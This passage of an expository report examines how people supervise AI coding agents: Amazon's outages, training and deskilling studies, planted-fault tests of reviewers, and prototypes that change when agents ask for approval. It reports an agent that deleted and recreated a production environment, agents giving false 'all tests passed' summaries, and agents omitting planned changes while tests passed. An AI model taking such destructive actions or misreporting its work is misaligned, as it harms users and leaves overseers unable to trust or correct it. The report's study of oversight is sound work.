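Replit changed what its agent could access, but a company can also require a more competent person to approve the work. In March 2026, after four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in a week, senior vice president Dave Treadwell reportedly planned to make junior and mid-level engineers get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes (*Financial Times*, summarised in Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*).

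Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The internal documents suggest that Amazon at least planned more checks. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) says CNBC obtained documents in which Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established. Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. The *Financial Times* reported that an early version of a meeting document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents, but that the reference was removed before the meeting. The temporary measures covered about 335 systems, according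 to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

These accounts are compatible if Amazon added checks for critical systems whether or not an engineer had used AI. Or Treadwell may have proposed senior approval and the company didn't adopt it. The public evidence therefore doesn't establish that Amazon ever had such a rule.

Amazon does confirm a different rule, "mandatory peer review for production access", which it introduced after a December 2025 outage at AWS, its cloud business. According to GeekWire's summary of the *Financial Times* account, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption reportedly lasted 13 hours. Amazon blames incorrectly configured access permissions and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The rule requires a second person,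 but Amazon doesn't say that the person must be senior.

It isn't clear what the engineers saw before the outage. Amazon told CRN (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*) that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but users can configure which actions it may take. A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention. If so, reading authorization prompts carefully would not have helped, but a colleague who reviewed the agent's access beforehand might have noticed the mistake in the role.

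Senior approval might not have prevented the wiki incident either. An experienced engineer might have known that the advice was out of date, but a reviewer who saw only the resulting change might not have learned where the advice came from. The code review experiments gave little evidence that years of experience help reviewers find defects. A company would probably do better to choose a reviewer who knows the affected system, whatever their rank.

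Such rules also take a lot of reviewers' time. If five junior engineers each submit four AI-assisted changes a day and each change takes 12 minutes to check, their senior colleague spends four hours a day on approvals. The newsletter Last Week in AWS objected that mandatory peer review depends on the people Amazon has been laying off. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Roytburg. The October cuts, nearly half of the total, fell mostly on middle managers, so the total doesn't show how many qualified reviewers left.

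Before requiring senior engineers to approve changes, a company could test whether they catch more harmful changes than junior engineers do. It could mix changes that caused past outages with harmless ones and ask both groups which they would reject. The engineers shouldn't know which changes caused outages, because a mistake that looks obvious after an outage may have been hard to see beforehand.

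## Can the skills be taught, and do they last?

A company with too few competent supervisors can try to train more, but training helps only if people catch a larger share of faults and continue to do so. Relying on agents may also erode the knowledge people need to check the agents' work, as Bainbridge warned that automation could do to plant operators. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from simulated plants, airports, offices and hospitals, because few researchers have trained people to supervise coding agents.

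### Letting people see the machine fail

One kind of training lets people experience a machine's failures before they rely on it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 people who ran a simulated plant, where an automatic system raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults that set off no alarm, while the others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missing alarms later relied less on the alarms and made fewer errors of omission. But they checked the system's diagnoses no more carefully than the others, and they followed wrong ones about as often.

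In another simulation with 24 people, training that included rare failures did make participants look up more information before accepting an aid's advice, although some still checked too little. Both experiments were too small to show how large the benefit is or to rule out a moderate effect on errors of commission.

People may learn to watch only for the kind of failure they have seen. A developer who has watched an agent delete the wrong file may become careful about deletions and still believe the agent's false report that all tests passed. Training should therefore include several kinds of failure, such as a silent defect, a command aimed at the wrong database and a false summary.

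### Planted items at airports

Airport screeners encounter planted threats throughout their careers. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether it was planted.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted items shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, during which the share detected rose. Practice may have helped, but the airport may also have selected better screeners, and it replaced as little as a tenth of the images each year, so people could have learned to recognize them. The study had no comparison group that worked without planted items. A separate study of a computer-based course gives better evidence that practice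 works. Screeners' test scores in that study improved strongly for guns, knives, explosives and other prohibited items.

Planted items are more clearly useful for measuring skill. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found them in 79% of tests. The odds of finding the real item were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's planted-item score. However, screeners detected a larger share of the planted items than of the real ones, so a score of 90% on planted items doesn't mean that a screener catches 90% of real threats.

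One reason may be that some planted items look fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta et al., 2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images with planted items. About a third contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems appeared in 65% of images where the item lay among loose objects in a tray, but in 8% of those where it was in a bag. Screeners could learn to look for these signs instead of for weapons. Developers could do the same if planted commands looked different from the ones their agent normally writes.

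Adding a second reviewer may help a team catch as many real faults as planting items would. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding known cases to the images did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

### Phishing training at work

Phishing emails, like permission prompts, usually arrive while people are busy with something else. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports on a trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The employer randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to none, then sent them all simulated phishing emails about once a month over eight months in 2023. Employees who clicked the link saw a lesson if they were in a training group and an error page if they were in the control group.

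Training lowered the average click rate by only about 2 percentage points. The wording of the email mattered far more, with 1–2% of people clicking on the least tempting emails and up to 30% on the most tempting. Without a control group, the employer could have made its training look successful by sending less tempting emails afterward. A software team would make the same mistake if it planted easier faults after a course than before it.

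Most employees received little training. Only those who clicked saw a lesson, typically 10% in a given month, and more than half of the lessons lasted under ten seconds. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but careful people may be more likely to finish a lesson and less likely to click anyway. Those who completed more static lessons clicked more later. The trial therefore shows that training delivered this way achieves little, but several hours of supervised practice might still work.

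The effects of even good training may not last. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people's scores on security tests rose after training but returned to their earlier level within four to five months, and another in which the benefit disappeared after a month. They also cite an experiment where lessons worked no better than emails warning of consequences for failing future tests. Perhaps much of the benefit comes from reminding people of the danger, which would fit the experiment by Braz and colleagues where a single instruction to look for security problems greatly raised detection. If so, a team may get more from a short reminder before a risky review than from an annual course, at least until people stop noticing the reminder.

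### Practice with AI-written code

Universities have begun to give students faulty AI-written work to correct. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) analyses a programming assignment at the University of Auckland that 917 students attempted. Each student described a program in words, and an AI model wrote the code. If the code was correct, the researchers' software usually replaced it with a version containing a small bug, such as counting each negative number twice.

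When the first code a student received contained a planted bug, 68% edited the code before asking the AI again, and 92% of those who did so got it working without further AI help. When the AI had made its own mistake, usually because it misunderstood the request, only 45% edited the code first. The students evidently practised reading and repairing code. But the instructions warned them to expect mistakes, and the supplied tests failed whenever the code had a planted bug. Students therefore had to locate and fix a bug they had been alerted to, whereas a supervisor has to suspect a defect when no test has failed. The study also had no control group and did not test the students later.

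*Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas, 2026) describes a randomised comparison with 220 students on an algorithms course at Purdue University. For three assignments, half the students solved a hard problem while the others looked for errors in ChatGPT's attempt at one. The groups then swapped roles for three more assignments. The researchers found no significant difference in exam results, including on questions that matched the assignments.

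This exercise was worth only 10 points of each 100-point assignment, so it may have been too small a part of the course to affect the exams either way. Every student had also done both kinds of exercise by the final exam, so a difference in overall scores was unlikely. The exams tested knowledge of algorithms, not the ability to find errors in AI-written work. The result is mildly reassuring for teachers who want to add such exercises, but it doesn't show that the exercises make students better supervisors.

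The closest evidence that people can learn to find silent defects is still the gym experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which participants improved after feedback within a single session.

### Learning less while working with AI

People can also fail to learn because an AI does the work that would have taught them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers, most of them professionals or freelancers. They all had to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none had used before. A random half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

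The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin report this as 17%, though it is about 15% of the available points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and solving those errors may have taught them how the library behaves. The AI group was not significantly faster on average.

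How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
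| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more capable, so the table can't show that telling everyone to ask such questions would close the gap.

Shen and Tamkin's paper does not prove that AI makes people "slower and dumber", a conclusion some readers drew and Goedecke questions in *How does AI impact skill formation?*. Nobody lost a skill they already had, and the people who pasted in the AI's code finished fastest. The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants had less reason to learn Trio than if their job required it. They took the quiz immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted. Shen and Tamkin expect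 coding agents to have a larger effect than a chat assistant, because agents require even less participation, but they did not test an agent.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited the code directly, and the other used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The agent users finished faster and more accurately, but they did much worse on questions about their own code, scoring more than 0.8 standard deviations lower.

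Students who had scored higher on a programming quiz beforehand understood their code better, whether they used the chatbot or the agent. Among chatbot users, the higher scorers also made better games. Nearly all the agent users made good games, so a manager couldn't have told from the games alone which of them understood their code.

The students answered without seeing their code, apart from snippets in some questions. A supervisor can normally open the file, so some of the missing knowledge may be easy to recover. Balepur and colleagues also had all the students add features to their games with only the chatbot for help. The agent users did slightly better, probably because they started from more complete games, but they did worse after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version. That adjustment is hard to interpret. Someone who builds a good game with little help is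 probably a stronger programmer than someone who builds an equally good one with an agent, and a 12-question quiz may not detect the difference.

Other research also suggests the effect depends on what the AI replaces. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's unaided skill grew less when AI help replaced their own reasoning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement, except among people who had been on teams for elite contests. Both findings are correlations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale, partly because companies and researchers can observe how people use their skills much more easily than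 how they acquire them.

### Losing a skill

Researchers have studied whether experts lose skills they already have by looking at doctors who perform colonoscopies with an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

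Nobody randomly assigned doctors or patients, so the second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas. The season or another change at the centres could also have contributed.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

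| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI. But after adjusting for differences between patients, the study found no significant change in either group's results from before they had the AI to afterwards.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the Norwegian results don't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors extends to 24% lower odds of finding a growth, which would reduce their rate from 28.3% to about 23%. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on their own than conventionally trained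 doctors, but the study looked back at the records of only six people.

These doctors also kept guiding the camera and searching the screen themselves while the AI marked what it detected. A developer who hands a whole task to an agent stops practising much of it, so the medical results may understate how much skill a supervisor could lose over several years.

### Testing supervisors with planted faults

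A team can find out how its own supervisors are doing by planting harmless faults in their work:

1. Collect faults from past incidents, near misses and rejected changes. Someone who knows the system confirms that each one is really wrong.
2. Present them among sound requests, in the same tools and style as the agent's real ones. Software intercepts the answer, so that a planted command never runs and a planted defect never reaches the main code.
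3. Record wrongful refusals of sound requests as well as the faults caught.
4. Tell the supervisor about each planted fault soon afterwards, whether they caught it or not.

For the online shop, one planted prompt could show the command that empties the invoice table, with the live database's address beside it. A planted defect could stop the shop from invoicing a customer for a second order on the same day.

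Suppose a supervisor catches 12 of 20 planted faults, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the supervisor may be missing most faults or catching more than three-quarters of them. The next table shows how slowly the interval narrows as the number of planted faults grows. It also shows how many requests the supervisor would have to answer if the team planted faults in 3% of them, about the rate at the airport.

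| Faults caught | 95% interval | Requests needed at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 39–78% | 667 |
| 30 of 50 | 46–72% | 1,667 |
| 60 of 100 | 50–69% | 3,333 |
| 120 of 200 | 53–67% | 6,667 |

At 40 requests a day, even the smallest test takes about 17 working days. Planting faults in a fifth of requests would cut that to two and a half days, but people miss fewer faults when faults are common, so the score would probably overstate the supervisor's skill.

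A test with 20 faults is also too small to show from one person's scores whether a training course worked. If a supervisor catches 12 of 20 faults before the course and 16 of 20 new ones afterwards, the 95% confidence interval for the change in their detection rate runs from about 8 percentage points worse to 44 points better.

Comparing supervisors with each other is just as hard. Psychologists use "reliability" for the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. At the airport, about 100 planted items gave a reliability of 0.7. Buser and colleagues found that the Spearman–Brown formula predicts well what happens when a test is *k* times as long:

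new reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*),

where *r* is the original reliability. For 20 items instead of 100, *k* is 0.2, and the reliability falls to about 0.32. Two-thirds of the variation between scores would then be chance. Developers may differ from each other more than screeners do, which would make the test more reliable, but a team shouldn't assume so.

Pooling a team's results gives a better estimate if the faults are varied. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) shows why this matters, using a test of AI reviewers. One method found planted defects in 22 of 24 attempts and another in 14 of 24, a difference that looked significant (*p* = 0.017). But the 24 attempts were three repeats of the same eight cases. The difference was no longer significant after a correction for the repeats (*p* = 0.0625), and Kwon concluded that the test needed more cases, not more repeats.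 Likewise, if ten supervisors each see the same 20 faults, their 200 answers are still weak evidence of how the team would handle faults unlike those 20.

A team could use the same method to evaluate training. It would randomly choose half of its supervisors to take a course, then test everyone. Three months later, before the other half takes the course, it would test everyone again with new faults. The first test would show whether the course helped, and the second whether the gain lasted.

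### What the tests cost

If a supervisor spends ten minutes investigating each of 20 planted faults, the test takes more than three hours, plus preparation time, and none of that work improves a product. If the planted faults make supervisors more suspicious, the extra wrongful refusals also take time.

Planted faults can distort supervisors' picture of the agent. If 1% of real requests are bad and the team adds planted faults to another 3%, three of every four bad requests a supervisor sees will be tests. A supervisor who doesn't know this may conclude that the agent is four times as unreliable as it is. One who does know may treat a suspicious command as a game, or assume that it can't do any harm. Telling supervisors promptly which faults were planted corrects the overestimate, but it doesn't stop them from taking suspicious commands less seriously.

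A test can also create false reassurance. Buser and colleagues warn that airport screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted item. A screener who finds a planted item therefore has to examine the bag again without it. A developer who catches a planted defect should likewise review the change again after the software removes the defect.

Secret tests may damage trust between developers and their managers. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees welcomed simulated phishing as a chance to learn, but they also cite research that links it to stress and fatigue. A team can reduce the risk by telling developers that tests will happen, but not when, and by using early results only to improve training and prompts.

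Using the scores against individuals is harder to justify. Under European rules, airport screeners who fall below a minimum score on planted items must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when scores have such consequences. Reaching that level took an average of 214 planted items per screener over six months. A supervisor who saw two planted faults a week would need about two years to see that many.

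## Prototypes that change when and how an agent asks

Most coding agents ask every supervisor for approval in the same way, however good that person is at catching faults. Researchers have built prototypes that adjust the request. An agent can vary:

- how often it asks;
- when in the task it asks;
- what it asks about, such as one command or a whole plan;
- how much it explains;
- whom it asks.

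An agent can decide when and how to ask based on a person's preferences or their skill. These can lead to different choices, because a developer who wants few questions about database settings may also be likely to miss a bad setting.

Most prototypes adapt the agent's requests to the user's preferences, which are relatively easy to observe because each click records a choice. But Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference, because the user may be approving out of fatigue.

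### Learning from a developer's decisions

Hedwig is a coding agent that asks less often about the kinds of change a developer usually approves. Before building it, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to do so only when something risky or unexpected came up. Hedwig works as follows:

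1. The developer writes rules in ordinary language. Hedwig sorts them into hard limits, such as never changing the live system's settings, and looser guidance, such as reusing existing code. Software enforces the limits, while the guidance goes into the language model's instructions when it is relevant.
2. When the agent proposes an action, Hedwig checks the hard limits. A statistical model then scores the action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much other code it could affect and how often the developer has refused similar changes.
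3. In a demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 ran silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also ran, but Hedwig listed them in a summary. Only actions below 0.20 waited for the developer.
4. Each approval or refusal adjusts the statistical model. Five approvals for one file make Hedwig less likely to ask about it again, and three refusals make it more likely. The developer can also withdraw trust for one topic without resetting the rest.

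Running an action first and listing it afterwards would be dangerous for a command that empties a live database table, and Hedwig doesn't yet account for whether an action can be undone.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. Hedwig and Claude Code each made 11 changes to a small program, and another language model judged which changes each developer would want to be asked about. For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked about all four changes that needed a question and two that didn't. Claude Code, which was given the same preferences in written instructions, asked about two of the four. The permissive developer needed no questions, but Hedwig asked four. Claude Code asked none.

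These counts come from a single run. Hedwig began with 20 invented decisions by each developer and used them three times. Shukla and colleagues call the evaluation illustrative. It measured whether Hedwig asked when the developer would have wanted it to, but it included no real supervisors, so it can't show whether anyone would have caught more faults.

It is also unclear what Hedwig learned. Shukla and colleagues define a positive shift in a feature's weight as one that makes Hedwig more likely to approve a change without asking. The weight on risky types of change rose by 0.24 after training on a cautious developer's decisions and fell by 0.33 after training on a permissive developer's. By that definition, the cautious developer's refusals made Hedwig more likely to approve risky changes without asking. The definition may be misstated, but anyone adopting such a system should test whether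 refusals make it ask more often.

### Predicting choices about data

Software can also try to predict a person's answer and skip the question. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025; not the team that surveyed 203 developers) asked about 200 people to imagine training a personal assistant and decide which data it could share for tasks such as booking travel. Their options were to share always, just this time, not this time or never.

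The predictor gave a language model a person's earlier choices, along with details such as their age range and attitude to privacy. It also gave the model the highest-confidence suggestions from a second program, which looked for people who had made similar choices, much as online shops do to recommend products.

The predictor matched people's choices 85.1% of the time. When it answered only the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time. A program that allowed every request in the test would have matched 69% of people's choices. With no record of a person's earlier choices, the predictor did slightly worse than that, at 66.9%. With choices from one to four earlier tasks, it reached 77.7%.

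The test was probably easier than real use, because it included only "always" and "never" answers. People who chose "just this time" may have been less sure, and their choices may have been harder to predict. Sharing data against a person's wishes is also a more serious error than withholding it, and the predictor would have done so in 15% of the cases where the person had answered "never."

A correct prediction can also repeat a poor decision. Wu and colleagues deliberately included some data that the tasks didn't need. Participants agreed to share such data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and still agreed 38% of the time when they recognized it wasn't. A predictor trained on these answers would learn to share unnecessary data for the people who most needed help recognizing it.

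The gap between 78% and 38% suggests that knowing what a task requires helps people refuse, though people who recognized unnecessary data may also have cared more about privacy. An assistant could tell people which data a task needs before they decide, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

### Choosing when to ask

An agent that asks after every step wastes the supervisor's time, but one that asks only at the end may have to redo most of its work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents and found that they usually looked at the result, searched for the first wrong step, told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the rest.

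Zhou and colleagues turned this sequence into a formula. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and the agent will next ask at step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [*D* + *F* + *R* + *V*(*m* − 1)].

The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *C* is the time to confirm the result at *j*, *D* the time to inspect the steps up to *m*, *F* the time to explain the correction and *R* the time the agent takes to redo steps *m* to *j*. *V*(*k*) is the shortest expected time to finish from step *k* if the agent chooses its later checkpoints well. A program works backwards from the end of the task, trying each possible next checkpoint and keeping the one with the lowest *T*.

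If each step succeeds 90% of the time, an agent gets through four steps without an error 66% of the time and eight steps 43% of the time. Long runs are risky, but frequent checks take time. In a simulated 16-step task, it was best for the agent to ask after nearly every step when steps succeeded 70% of the time or less, and only at the end when they succeeded 99% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the calculated checkpoints and a single check at the end. Tasks took 13.5% less time with the checkpoints (an average of 229 seconds, compared with 265), and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

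Nearly all the benefit came from errors early in a task, where checkpoints reduced the time taken by about 29%. They reduced it by about 2% when the error came in the middle and increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Zhou and colleagues also designed the agent to be error-prone. At the step accuracies they assumed, it had about a one-in-three chance of finishing a task correctly. The saving would probably be smaller with current coding agents on routine work.

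The formula assumes that a user who checks will notice any error. But in the first study, the eight participants missed an error in 5 of 40 tasks. A missed error can also misdirect the rest of the search, because once a user confirms a step, the model treats everything before it as correct.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could schedule checkpoints using each person's checking speed, but speed is a poor measure of skill. The formula spaces checkpoints further apart when confirming takes longer, so a careful developer who reads every line could get fewer chances to intervene than one who glances at the screen. The formula is also based only on time, though Zhou and colleagues propose mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

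### Asking about a plan

An agent can also ask for one decision about a plan before it writes any code. In HULA, an earlier system, engineers had to approve a plan that identified the files to change. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports that they approved 82% of the plans HULA successfully generated, but notes that approval doesn't establish how carefully anyone read the plan. Six of the ten practitioners interviewed for the paper described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or moving straight on.

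Felder and colleagues built Waypoint to make plans easier to challenge:

1. The agent reads the repository without changing any code. It then writes a plan that states what is out of scope and which sources it couldn't inspect.
2. The plan marks whether each important assumption rests on the code, a named outside source, a test still to come or nothing but the agent's assertion. It also explains major decisions and the alternatives the agent rejected.
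3. The developer comments on particular passages, rejects assumptions, edits the text or adds conditions that the finished work must meet. The agent revises the plan, and the developer can repeat the process.
4. Once the developer accepts the plan, the agent writes the code. It records evidence for each condition it can check and leaves the others for a person to judge.

In the invoice example, such a plan might contain the assumption "no customer needs two invoices in one day", with no supporting evidence. A developer who knows the business could reject that assumption before the agent writes the faulty fix. Someone who doesn't know that customers order twice in a day might accept it, although the missing evidence would at least give them a reason to ask a colleague.

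Felder and colleagues compared Waypoint with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. Sixteen people each planned two new features for a bookmark manager they hadn't seen before, one with Waypoint and the other with an ordinary plan mode. They spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising the Waypoint plan and 8.2 minutes on the other, including time when the agent was revising.

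Participants used some of the extra time to make more requests and corrections. With Waypoint, they made 20 requests for tests, conditions or evidence, compared with 6 with the ordinary modes, and 15 corrections or additions to what the software should do, compared with 7. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan without further changes.

It is less clear that they understood the plan better. Fifteen of the 16 said Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do, but their scores on a three-question quiz didn't differ significantly. The quiz was a limited test, since two of its questions were about the existing code. Still, confidence has been a poor guide in other experiments, and a well-organized plan could make people more willing to approve it without helping them spot its flaws.

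The agents then carried out all 32 plans. Every result passed the researchers' tests of the requested features, but so did 16 versions that agents wrote without a plan. The tests were therefore too easy to show whether reviewing a plan improves the code. One result from an ordinary plan passed even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes.

Comparing the code with participants' own requests showed a larger difference. Of the requests that had entered a plan and could be checked afterwards, the agents followed 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with the ordinary modes. Six of the seven requests they missed with the ordinary modes concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. Waypoint instructs the agent to run and record checks, so the difference may come from those instructions rather than from better review. Nobody planted false assumptions in the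 plans, so the study can't show what share people would catch.

### Estimating how reliable the supervisor is

No published system appears to estimate a supervisor's skill, adjust its requests to that skill, and test whether people then catch more faults. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes one part of this, testing whether reviewers notice planted faults. Anthropic has rated people's expertise from their transcripts, but for research, not to decide what its agent should ask them.

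*READY or Not* (2026) includes human reliability in its formula for the combined success rate of an agent and its reviewers. The formula adds the share of cases the agent completes correctly on its own to the share that reviewers successfully resolve. For example, an agent might handle 80% of cases alone, get 95% of those right and send the other 20% to a person. With the same agent and the same rule for asking, the overall success rate would be 94% if reviewers resolved 90% of the cases they received, but 84% if they resolved 40%.

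Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets worse as requests accumulate. After ℓ requests, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, half of the dangerous actions at the 50th and a fifth from the 65th onward.

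Turan applied this formula to 125 actions that an agent might attempt, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. With *C* at 25, asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous actions through. Asking about only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced that to 42%, because the reviewer was less tired when the dangerous requests arrived.

This simulation involved no people, and the benefit of asking less follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Turan also assumes that every reviewer starts out perfect, so the model covers workload but not skill.

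### An expert and a novice

A system could combine an estimate of skill with the earlier formula for what a check is worth. Suppose an action has a 2% chance of being unwanted, and an unwanted action takes 500 minutes to repair. The expected loss is 10 minutes, while asking takes 2 minutes of somebody's time.

In this example, asking takes 2 minutes. Asking an expert who catches 60% of unwanted actions saves 6 minutes of repair, while asking a novice who catches 10% saves only 1 minute. An agent that asks only when asking saves more time than it takes would ask the expert but not the novice, who is less able to check its actions. It would stop asking anyone who catches less than 20%.

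The novice's agent would then run the action without a check, at an expected loss of 10 minutes each time. That is slightly better than asking the novice a question they can't answer well, which loses an expected 11 minutes, but the agent has other options. The table assumes that a clearer explanation would triple the novice's detection rate, that passing the request to the expert takes an extra minute, and that a 1-minute backup would cut the repair time from 500 minutes to 50.

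| What the agent does | Repair time saved | Time spent | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the expert | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Asks the novice | 1 minute | 2 minutes | −1 minute |
| Asks the novice with a clearer explanation | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Passes the novice's request to the expert | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Makes a backup and doesn't ask | 9 minutes | 1 minute | 8 minutes |

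The prompt could explain the risk more clearly by telling the novice that the command permanently deletes every row and that the address belongs to the live database. If this raises their detection rate from 10% to 30%, asking becomes worthwhile, but by so little that one more minute of reading would erase the net saving. The improvement is far from certain. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave people a clearer display of an agent's work, they became more confident but not meaningfully more accurate.

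An agent can also send its request to someone other than its user. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), a design for healthcare, AI agents check each other's assessments and pass riskier cases to higher tiers and to clinicians. Many requests for human review came when the AI agents were more than 90% confident but the system judged the risk to be high. A coding agent could likewise ask whoever maintains the live database to review a command that affects it, even if the agent seems sure. But experts have limited time, and if every novice's requests go to the same person, that person may tire and catch far fewer than 60%.

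The agent could make its work reversible by copying the invoice table before emptying it, or by creating a separate practice database and leaving the original alone. This works best in the example because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem. It also makes asking less valuable, because once a backup has cut the expected loss to 1 minute, even the expert would save only 0.6 minutes by checking. But a backup can't undo sending an email or leaking a password, so those actions still need someone who can judge them.

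A person's detection rate varies with the kind of defect, although the example gives each person a single rate. In the gym experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed some silent defects far more often than others. The same developer could be the expert for an invoicing rule and the novice for a database command, so an agent would need to estimate the developer's detection rate separately for each kind of request.

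## Should an agent adapt its requests to the supervisor's apparent skill?

When a coding agent sends everyone the same permission prompts, a database administrator may have to read an explanation they don't need, while someone who has never used a database has to approve a command they can't judge. Adapting the requests could help both. But an agent that overestimates someone's skill could skip the only approval request that would have prevented a disaster. The danger depends mostly on what the agent adapts, because choosing the wrong explanation does less harm than failing to ask for approval.

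### The case for adapting

Research on teaching gives the best support for adapting explanations. Guidance that helps beginners learn tends to help less when people know more, and it can even make them learn less. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) attributes it to the limits of working memory. Beginners have to keep many unfamiliar elements in mind at once, and guidance makes up for knowledge they lack. Experts have already organized those elements into larger units, so they have to do extra work to reconcile the guidance with what they know.

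When an agent asks to run the command that empties the invoice table, a novice may need every part of it explained, while an expert needs to be told only that the address is that of the live database. If the request also explains the rest, the expert could miss that fact.

Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes an experiment with extracts from Shakespeare. Novices learned more when each line came with a modern translation and notes, but experts did better with the original text alone because they couldn't help checking the notes against their own interpretations.

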